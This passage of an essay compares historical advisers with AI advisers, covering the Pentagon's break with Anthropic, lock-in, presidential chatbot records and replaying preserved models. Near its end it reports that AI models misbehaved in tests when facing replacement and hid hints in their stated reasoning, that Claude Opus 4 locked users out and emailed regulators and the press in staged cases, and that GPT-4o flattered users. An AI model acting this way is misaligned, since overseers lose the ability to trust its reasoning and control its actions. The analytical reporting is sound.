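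A law firm checks for conflicts by comparing the names of a new client and its opponents with a list of existing clients. To do the same, a provider with hundreds of millions of users would have to read their conversations closely enough to work out who was in dispute with whom, which would create the risk that the check is meant to prevent. It makes more sense to limit what the provider keeps. A government can require in its contract that the company delete conversations at once and not train on them, and can have an auditor inspect who has had access. It can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so that the model's developer never receives the questions. The opposition would need the same arrangement on computers that the government does not control.

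## Bismarck's dismissal and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic: how hard an adviser is to replace

A government that objects to a provider's terms can stop using its model, just as a monarch could dismiss a minister. In March 1890 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, dismissed Otto von Bismarck, who had led Prussia and then Germany for nearly 28 years. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using AI models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Neither leader could be sure what he would lose by ending the relationship. The final confrontation with Bismarck lasted five days, while the Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude.

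### Wilhelm II and Bismarck

Bismarck became minister-president of Prussia in 1862 and chancellor of the new German Empire in 1871. Only the emperor could appoint or dismiss a chancellor. For most of Bismarck's career the emperor was Wilhelm I. When they disagreed about something important, Bismarck would offer to resign, and Wilhelm, who could not imagine governing without him, often gave way. He is said to have answered one such offer, in 1877, with "Never".

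His grandson Wilhelm II came to the throne in June 1888, aged 29, and wanted to rule for himself. A new emperor had also ended Wei Zhongxian's power at the Ming court, though Bismarck stayed in office for another 21 months. He and Wilhelm disagreed about how to deal with strikers and socialists, and Bismarck spent months at a time on his country estates while his opponents talked to the emperor.

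In early March 1890 Bismarck tried to regain control by reminding the other Prussian ministers of an 1852 order that required them to consult the minister-president before reporting to the king. On 15 March Wilhelm told him to have the order withdrawn and accused him of holding back a consul's reports of Russian troop movements. Both complaints were about Bismarck's control over who and what reached the king. Bismarck would not give up the order, and after further demands from the palace he wrote a letter of resignation on 18 March, which Wilhelm accepted two days later.

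Wilhelm I and Wilhelm II had the same legal power to dismiss Bismarck, but only Wilhelm I thought that losing him would do too much damage.

### The treaty with Russia

Wilhelm II may have misjudged what Germany would lose by dismissing Bismarck. In 1887 Bismarck had made a secret agreement with Russia, the Reinsurance Treaty. Each country promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with another great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. The treaty was due to expire in June 1890. Russia's ambassador had authority to renew it for six years, and Wilhelm at first told him that Germany would agree.

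The new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, was a general with almost no experience of diplomacy. Bismarck's son Herbert, who ran the Foreign Office, resigned soon after his father. Caprivi therefore depended on the remaining officials, and the most influential of them, Friedrich von Holstein, opposed renewing the treaty. They argued that it conflicted with Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary and would cause great damage if Russia revealed it. Caprivi and Wilhelm let it lapse. Caprivi reportedly said that Bismarck could juggle five balls, while he himself could manage only two. By 1894 Russia and France were allies, and Germany had to plan for a war on two fronts.

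It is hard to say how much of this the dismissal caused. Bismarck himself had damaged relations with Russia in 1887, when he stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, and Russia turned to lenders in Paris. The officials' objections were also reasonable. Bismarck was almost 75, and a foreign policy that only he could operate would soon have failed anyway. A longer handover to someone who understood the treaties might have saved more than keeping him another year or two.

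### Turnover and fixed terms

Most modern governments change their advisers much more often. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution has tracked turnover in the most senior posts in the US president's office. During each president's first four years, 63 per cent of these posts changed hands under George W. Bush, 71 per cent under Barack Obama and 92 per cent under Trump. If people leave at a steady rate, the average stay is 4 / −ln(1 − share) years, or about 4.0, 3.2 and 1.6 years respectively.

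A new adviser has not spent years defending the old policy and may judge it more freely. Turnover also ends personal ties, including harmful ones. J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its predecessor for 48 years, and several presidents were reluctant to dismiss him, partly because they worried about what was in his files. In 1976, four years after his death, Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term.

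Successors also have a reason to expose their predecessors' mistakes, since they would otherwise take the blame for them. The economists Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied this in 2010 at a bank that regularly rotated its loan officers among borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news.

Suppose a loan officer loses 2 points of reputation by admitting a bad loan, and 5 if somebody else discovers it. If the officer will keep handling the borrower and there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone else will notice, hiding the problem loses the officer 1 point on average, so the officer hides it. If a successor is about to take over and would notice 80 per cent of the time, hiding it loses 4 points on average, and the officer does better to admit it.

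Frequent turnover also has drawbacks. A new adviser knows less than the old one, and an adviser who is about to leave government work altogether may have little reason to protect their reputation.

### The order to stop using Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the American dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

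Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product within the law. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department.

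Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A government that makes both threats probably has the power to dismiss its adviser but is unsure how much it would lose by doing so.

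Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the formal reasons in a memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and complained about the company's hostility in the press. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it was deployed on military systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden changes, which is harder to rule out because testers can miss them. But the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other company's AI model,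 so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

### The phase-out

Some civilian agencies blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Pentagon needed longer, partly because Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps the military sort intelligence and prioritise targets. The United States was also at war with Iran. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a CBS News report that the military used Claude in the war after the ban. *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (McNamee) cites Washington Post sources who said the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready.

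Two weeks before the break, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had already quoted an official as saying there would have to be "an orderly replacement". In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

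Some parts of the military moved faster. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a colonel who said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Korean site iNews24, retelling a BBC report of 5 October, wrote that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude but had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained it.

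| Part of the government | What happened | Time since Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Same day |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | About a week |
| Marine Corps | Said it would not use Claude in Maven | Three weeks |
| Pentagon's classified systems | Moved about 90 per cent of the work | Six and a half months |
| Whole Pentagon | Stopped using Claude | Just over seven months |

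### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government-wide ban and one of the designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The other designation went to an appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify it (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

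Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, and the third dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a security risk.

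The courts disagreed about the punishment, but neither made the Pentagon keep Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor. She objected to the attempt to shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government and to stop contractors from dealing with the company at all. The Justice Department had backed away from the contractor ban, telling the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

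On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As of December 2026, the latest published rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude but do not let the administration ban it across the government.

The way a government dismisses one adviser also affects the others. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. A provider that has seen a competitor lose business after a public argument may not raise its next safety concern, much as the officials around Olivares learned to agree with him.

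### How lock-in develops

Lock-in is a state in which replacing an adviser costs so much that the principal keeps it despite being dissatisfied. With an AI system it can develop like this:

1. A department tries one system on a few tasks, often at a low price. In September 2026 the agency that handles purchasing for the US government was still offering Claude for $1 per user, as Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reports.
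2. Staff connect the system to their data and write instructions, templates and tests that suit it. Some of these will work less well with another model.
3. People learn where it goes wrong. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own way. An analyst who knows that a model misreads tables will check the tables, but that habit may not catch the mistakes of its replacement.
4. Staff get worse at doing the work without AI, or those who could do it leave.
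5. Replacing the system now means rebuilding each connection, passing new security reviews and retraining people, while the ordinary work continues.

Some evidence for the loss of skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall.

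Suppose a ministry wants to replace its AI. Rebuilding 30 connections at £50,000 each costs £1.5 million, retraining 4,000 people for ten hours at £50 an hour costs £2 million, and running both systems during the change costs £500,000, for a total of £4 million. If the ministry expects to keep the new system for two years, it should switch only for one worth at least £2 million a year more than the old one. The present provider can therefore raise its price, or let the value of its advice fall, by nearly £2 million a year without losing the ministry.

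Fast progress in AI can make switching harder to justify. If the ministry expects the rival's lead to last only six months, the rival has to be worth £8 million a year more than the current system to cover the cost of switching. But AI can now do much of the programming needed to rebuild the connections, which lowers that cost.

### Whether the Pentagon was locked in

The Pentagon was locked in for a while. It had no replacement ready, so it kept using, in wartime, a product that its own leadership had called a threat to national security. But lock-in only delayed the departure. Seven months is fairly quick for classified systems, since government software often takes months to change even when nobody objects.

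Other governments might find it harder to replace an AI provider. The Pentagon had a huge budget, a political order to leave Anthropic, and several American companies with strong models to choose from. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two of the alternatives arrived on the department's main AI platform on 31 August. A small country that relies on one foreign provider may have far fewer options.

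It is also unclear what the Pentagon lost. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the switch from Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to describe the switch as a success, and neither gave test results. Caprivi's officials also thought in 1890 that Germany could do without the Russian treaty, and the consequences took years to appear.

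One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which could not run AI agents or connect to an inbox. Claude would presumably have been slow there too, so the difference doesn't show how much the Pentagon lost by giving it up.

Michael also said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whichever company made it. The Pentagon now has models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Stan reports Sankar as saying that people who build applications choose among them. This should make the next model easier to dismiss. It may also make Maven harder to replace, because the connections to military data now run through Palantir's platform, whichever model is in use. Sankar says that being able to switch between models has driven Palantir's commercial growth.

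### The return of GPT-4o

People may also resist replacing an AI because they are fond of it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the models users could choose. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have it back.

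The users' loyalty is weak evidence that GPT-4o gave better advice. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered people too much, and some users may have missed being agreed with more than they missed accurate answers. But Altman said GPT-5 also seemed less capable than it was on its first day, because the system that chose which version answered each question had broken.

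Wilhelm I kept Bismarck by refusing to let him go, but GPT-4o's users could only complain, because OpenAI decided which models they could use. Their complaints kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, until OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people.

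### New models and retired models

Hegseth rejected Anthropic as a provider, and with it every model the company might supply later. In the other American case, OpenAI's users wanted an old model back but were content to stay with the company.

A new model from the same provider is therefore only partly a new adviser. It may have a different manner and make different mistakes, and the Pentagon tests each new version of a model before using it. But the same company trains it, often on much of the same data, and has the same commercial interests. Kim and colleagues found that models from one company tended to share more wrong answers than models from different companies. A government that replaces a model with its successor may get less of a new perspective than Wilhelm got from Caprivi, who at least disagreed with Bismarck about Russia.

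Unlike the loan officers at the bank, the successor also has no career to protect by exposing the old model's errors. Users such as a ministry can look for some of these errors themselves by putting a few hundred important questions from the past year to the new model and checking every answer that differs from the old model's. The ministry should also put the questions to another company's model.

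When a human adviser leaves, usually only one principal has to adjust. If advisers stay three years on average, about a third leave in a typical year, and newcomers can learn from those who remain. A provider that retires a model can withdraw it from every principal on the same day, even if the provider keeps a copy. If a hundred ministries had built their work around that model, all would need new instructions, tests and training in the same month.

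Whether a provider can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls, so OpenAI was able to take GPT-4o away from users overnight. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems, so the military was able to keep using them for months after breaking with the company.

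## The Pentagon Papers and President Trump's questions to Grok: leaks, memoirs and records

A dismissed adviser can still talk. Bismarck dictated his memoirs in retirement, and the first two volumes appeared in 1898, a few months after his death. The third, about his quarrel with Wilhelm II, did not go on sale until 1921, after Wilhelm had lost his throne.

Memoirs, leaks and official archives usually come too late to stop bad advice, though an adviser who expects exposure may be more careful. An AI adviser writes no memoirs, but most of its conversations leave a transcript, unlike most human conversations. Even so, the public learned that President Trump had questioned Grok about Venezuela because somebody in the room told a reporter.

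### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, ordered a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Thirty-six analysts produced about 7,000 pages, more than half of them copies of official documents. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the study, photocopied it in 1969 and later gave most of it to *The New York Times*, which began publishing extracts on 13 June 1971. The government went to court to stop publication, and on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers.

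The Pentagon Papers showed how far private advice had differed from public statements. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant defence secretary, described America's aims in the war as 70 per cent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent giving its people a better and freer life. That July George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned President Johnson that the United States would find it almost impossible to pull out once it had suffered heavy casualties. Johnson sent more troops the same month. By the time the public could read Ball's memo, more than 50,000 Americans had died in the war.

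The leak improved Ball's reputation, so exposure can reward good advice as well as punish bad. But the analysts had no access to White House files, so their study was much better evidence of what officials wrote to presidents than of what presidents thought when they read it.

A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of the 36 analysts had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the study, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would leak it was 52 per cent. If a single official had asked an AI to write the same history and shown it to nobody, the chance would have been 2 per cent.

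### Nixon's tapes and the Presidential Records Act

Richard Nixon, president since 1969, reacted to the leak by setting up a White House unit to stop further leaks. In September 1971 its members organised a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and two of them later helped plan the break-in at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building.

Nixon began secretly recording his conversations in February 1971. Investigators learned of the recordings in July 1973 from a former aide, Alexander Butterfield. On one tape Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, proposes that the CIA ask the FBI to stay out of the Watergate investigation, and Nixon agrees. The Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes. He released the transcript of that conversation on 5 August 1974 and resigned four days later. Another tape has a gap of eighteen and a half minutes that nobody has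 fully explained.

Presidents decided for themselves what to do with their papers for some 200 years, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). In September 1974 Nixon reached an agreement with the government that would eventually have let him destroy his tapes. Congress then took control of his papers and tapes, and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act for later presidents. The Act makes official White House records public property and sends them to the National Archives when a president leaves office. The president can keep some of them, including confidential advice, closed for up to 12 years.

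### Memoirs and memory

McNamara published his own account, *In Retrospect*, in 1995. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong", and described the questions about Vietnam that they had failed to ask. Few documents could have revealed so much about why able people kept giving bad advice. But the book appeared 27 years after he left the Pentagon, and he chose what went into it. Many readers thought he should have spoken out during the war.

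Even an honest witness can misremember. In June 1973 John Dean, Nixon's former White House counsel, described their meetings to the Senate in such detail that people called him a human tape recorder. *John Dean's Memory* (1981), by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, compared his testimony with the tapes, which had since become public, and found that hardly a word of his account of a meeting nine months before he testified was accurate. Dean remembered Nixon starting by telling him to sit down and praising his work, but Nixon did neither at that point. Dean also tended to exaggerate his own part. But he was right about what mattered most, that Nixon knew about the cover-up.

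### What TIME reported

When Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), published in TIME on 1 October and quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). US forces were then attacking boats that Trump alleged were smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall.

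American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that all the sources for the session are anonymous and that TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. When reporters asked Trump in September how he used AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to Han. Given Neisser's findings, it would be unwise to rely on the exact wording of an answer that one official remembered months later.

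*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation. Trump was already moving against Maduro. His administration had doubled the reward for Maduro's capture to $50 million in August 2025, and in October Trump had confirmed that he had authorised CIA operations in Venezuela. Some later accounts claimed more than TIME had reported. According to a TechCrunch headline, Grok encouraged Trump to capture Maduro, but the official had described a prediction, not a recommendation.

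It was also a very safe prediction. Venezuela has about 28 million people, so even if only one in twenty had celebrated, that would have been 1.4 million people. The celebrations are weak evidence that Grok understood the country. A more useful adviser might have told the president who would govern Venezuela afterwards, and perhaps Grok did, in a part of the answer that the official forgot or left out.

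To measure Grok's de facto power, an investigator would need to know what Trump would have done if Grok had predicted riots. A transcript could help by showing whether he spoke of the operation as already decided, but it could not establish what he would have done.

A witness told TIME about Trump's session with Grok, just as Butterfield revealed Nixon's tapes. When a president consults a human adviser in private, either of them can talk about it later. If Trump had typed the same questions alone in his bedroom, nobody else could have told TIME about them.

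### Raskin and Garcia's letter

On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two committees of the House of Representatives, wrote to Trump asking whether the report was true. In the letter, which House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published, they argue that any prompts he or his advisers gave a chatbot in the course of official duties belong to the United States, and so do the answers. Their argument applies the Act's definition of a presidential record, which has three parts:

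1. **Form.** The item is documentary material. A stored prompt or answer seems to qualify.
2. **Person.** The president, his immediate staff or an advisory part of his office created or received it.
3. **Purpose.** They did so in the course of activities that relate to the president's official or ceremonial duties, or affect how he carries them out.

The question about Maduro easily meets the third condition. The questions about Trump's legacy are less certain, because the Act excludes purely private material.

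Preserving the conversation would be harder if Trump was using Musk's phone or account. The Act would probably still cover it, but the White House might have no copy. Under a 2014 amendment, a president who sends an official message from a private account must copy it to an official one within 20 days. But the amendment defines such messages as communication "between individuals", and a court might well decide that Grok is not an individual.

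Raskin and Garcia gave three reasons for concern. Trump had consulted an error-prone chatbot but not Congress before using force. He had risked exposing secrets to a private company whose owner has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. A chatbot's owner can also change its answers, as xAI had done with Grok. To support the first point, they cited the Chinese cargo ship and the strike on an Iranian school, though nobody has shown that Grok played a part in either.

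The risk to secrecy is the most concrete of the three. Someone who read Trump's question would have learned, weeks before a secret raid, that he was thinking about capturing Maduro. That information was worth money, and in April 2026 the Justice Department charged an American soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. Nobody has reported that anyone at xAI read or misused the conversation.

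The two congressmen asked for a closed briefing by 11 November. According to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), the topics include how long the White House keeps AI conversations, whether providers may train on them, and whether anyone from outside the government was present when Trump consulted Grok.

The only public reply came from an unnamed official, who told Politico that "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (quoted in Kimmins 2026, *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). The official did not say whether a record of the session exists. The assurance also covers only records the law requires, and the administration had spent most of 2026 arguing that the Act could not require any.

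Raskin and Garcia could not force an answer, because members of the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on their own. Before the midterm elections, Cortellessa (2026) noted in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* that both were in line to chair their committees if the Democrats won the House. The Democrats won in November, so the two may have subpoena power when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

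### The lawsuit over the Act

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the whole Act was unconstitutional and that Trump "need not further comply" with it. The next day White House lawyers made record-keeping voluntary and told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances, according to *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by the watchdog group American Oversight. American Oversight sued with the American Historical Association, and other groups also sued.

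Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the challengers would probably win, and ordered White House staff to keep preserving records while the case continued. The administration appealed. It argues that Congress has no power to impose these rules on a president, that keeping so many records is a burden, and that advisers will be less frank if they expect others to read their advice. The challengers reply that the Supreme Court rejected very similar arguments in 1977, when it upheld the law on Nixon's papers. They add that a court can strike down the entire Act only if every part of it is invalid, or if the valid parts cannot work without the invalid ones.

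Some critics of the Act don't want presidents to own their papers. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who served under George W. Bush, told NPR that Congress could probably write a valid law on preserving records, but that the current one gives Congress and the public too much access.

The argument about frankness has some merit for human advisers. Ball might have written a blander memo if he had expected to read it in a newspaper. The argument hardly applies to an AI adviser, which has no career or friendships to protect. But a president who expects historians to read every prompt may avoid asking about something basic that he ought to know already. Closing the records for 12 years partly solves that problem.

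Three appeal judges heard the case on 16 October. According to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, the government's lawyer, John Bailey, warned that a future president might use the records to embarrass a predecessor's staff. Judge Cornelia Pillard called this "such a sad and such a partisan view". Judge Patricia Millett asked how presidents had managed to get reliable advice for decades under the Act. The judges also observed that a president who owned the papers could sell them.

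The third judge, Justin Walker, had doubts about the Act itself. He asked whether a foreign adversary could use AI to mine the stored records. His question is especially relevant to chat logs, since a rival would learn a great deal about how a president thinks from a complete archive of that president's questions.

As of early December 2026 the court had published no decision, so Bates's order still applied. The losing side may ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Trump's session with Grok was in December 2025, before the White House told staff that keeping records was voluntary. If staff followed the rules of the time and the conversation used a government account, a copy should exist. If it used Musk's account, xAI may hold the only copy.

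### What survives of a conversation with an AI

An AI adviser leaves different evidence behind from a human one, and some of it is better.

| What survives | What it can show | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir | Motives and doubts that nobody wrote down at the time | Accuracy, and whatever the author prefers to omit |
| Leaked or archived papers | What advisers wrote | Spoken advice, and what the principal made of it |
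| Tape | Exact words and tone of voice | Conversations in other rooms, and anything erased |
| Chat log | Every question and answer, with the times | Hidden instructions, and the reasons for an answer |
| Preserved model | How the same model answers the question again | The original conversation, unless somebody kept it |

A log can also become public quickly. Readers waited six years for Ball's memo, but New Scientist published part of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history in March 2025, after the British technology secretary mentioned in a January interview that he used it. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT answered the second question with a list of ten problems, including a lack of government support. Anyone could then compare that list with the policies his department announced.

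The department released only what Kyle had asked in his official role, so readers had to trust its judgement about which conversations were official. The German ministry that denied its minister had used chatbots in his role did not have to release anything.

Logs are also easy to lose. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 an American court ordered the company to keep such conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the company had to do so until September. If a user deleted an embarrassing exchange during those months, OpenAI may still have kept a copy.

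The provider's copy of a conversation weakens privacy but helps investigators. Nixon's recorders made only one copy, so when part of a tape went missing, nobody could recover those minutes. If a government hands over a chat log with a gap, a court can ask the provider for its copy and compare the two. This only works if the provider keeps logs, but the contract that best protects secrets requires the provider to delete them immediately. A government can meet both needs by sending each official conversation straight to its own archive and having the provider keep nothing.

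Even a complete log of a conversation may not show why a chatbot gave an answer. It usually leaves out the provider's system prompt, and often the stored details about the user and the web pages the chatbot consulted. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this can be misleading too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions, and some of the hints pointed to a wrong answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator would still be wise to test a stated reason.

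### Running the same model again

Investigators can test why a model answered as it did by asking it again, if somebody has preserved it. An inquiry into the Venezuela answer could go like this:

1. Load the version of Grok that Trump used.
2. Restore the system prompt, any stored details about the user and the web pages it consulted that day.
3. Ask the original question many times, because answers vary.
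4. Change one detail, such as the name of the person asking, and repeat.

Suppose Grok predicts celebrations in 90 of 100 runs when the user is Trump, and in 60 of 100 when the user is anonymous. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 12 points, so the inquiry could conclude from this 30-point gap that Grok had adapted its answer to the president. The inquiry could also ask Grok what might go wrong after Maduro's capture, to find out whether it would have warned Trump if he had asked.

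An inquiry cannot have a person advise again without hindsight. In 1971, Ball could not have forgotten six years of war and advised Johnson again from scratch. A preserved model has no hindsight if it cannot search today's news, because it has learned nothing since its training ended.

Replaying a conversation exactly is harder. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The other requests a server is handling can slightly change its arithmetic. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical. A provider could therefore make its conversations exactly repeatable if it used such software from the start and recorded the settings.

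All of this requires the old model to still exist. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company lasts. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has about later models, but it did not promise to act on them. Anthropic's reasons included that models might have interests of their own and that some had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked Anthropic to standardize the process.

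These interviews are unlikely to serve as memoirs, because a model does not normally remember its conversations with other users. A retired Claude could not tell the interviewer what it had advised a general during the war with Iran. The weights would be much more useful to an inquiry, but Anthropic promised only to keep them, not to give investigators access, and the promise could lapse if the company closed. An archive could avoid both problems by holding its own sealed copy of any model that a head of government regularly consults, though a provider would want strong guarantees against theft.

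### Models that report wrongdoing

Ellsberg decided for himself that the public should see the study. Some AI models have made similar decisions in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's behaviour, describes staged cases of serious wrongdoing by users. When the model had tools such as email and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of computer systems or wrote to the press and the police. In one example, it emailed American regulators about a company planning to falsify safety data from a drug trial.

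*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, examined this more systematically, with a range of models and invented cases of misconduct. Some model families reported to outsiders far more often than others. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or came with a detailed procedure. A ministry's chatbot would probably have procedures to follow, and it could not report anyone if it could not send messages.

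An AI adviser that no one can bribe or frighten would still make many false accusations if it acted as a whistleblower. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves serious wrongdoing, and a model reports every such case but also one innocent conversation in 1,000. About ten of every eleven reports would then accuse innocent people. A foreign intelligence service could also plant fake evidence of a scandal to trick the model into leaking secret documents. Ellsberg had worked on Vietnam for years, and he withheld the volumes on peace negotiations because he thought publishing them might do harm. A model that sees one folder of emails has far less information for making that kind of judgment.

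Officials with something to hide could choose a model that never reports anyone. Honest officials might stop discussing sensitive matters with a model that reports people, and so get worse advice.

Anthropic has decided against this kind of disclosure for now. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle. But it thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, and wants Claude to more or less rule out such reports without authorisation. Claude can still object or refuse to help. A government could also authorise a model in advance to alert one official, such as an inspector general, who would read the conversation and question the people involved before accusing anybody.

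## The torture memos and the Air Canada chatbot: legal responsibility for advice

An inspector general who finds terrible advice in a chatbot's transcripts may have few legal remedies. The law has seldom imposed serious penalties on people who advise governments badly. In 2002 two American government lawyers approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, and neither lost his licence or paid damages. By contrast, Air Canada had to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed the passenger about a refund.

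### The interrogation memos

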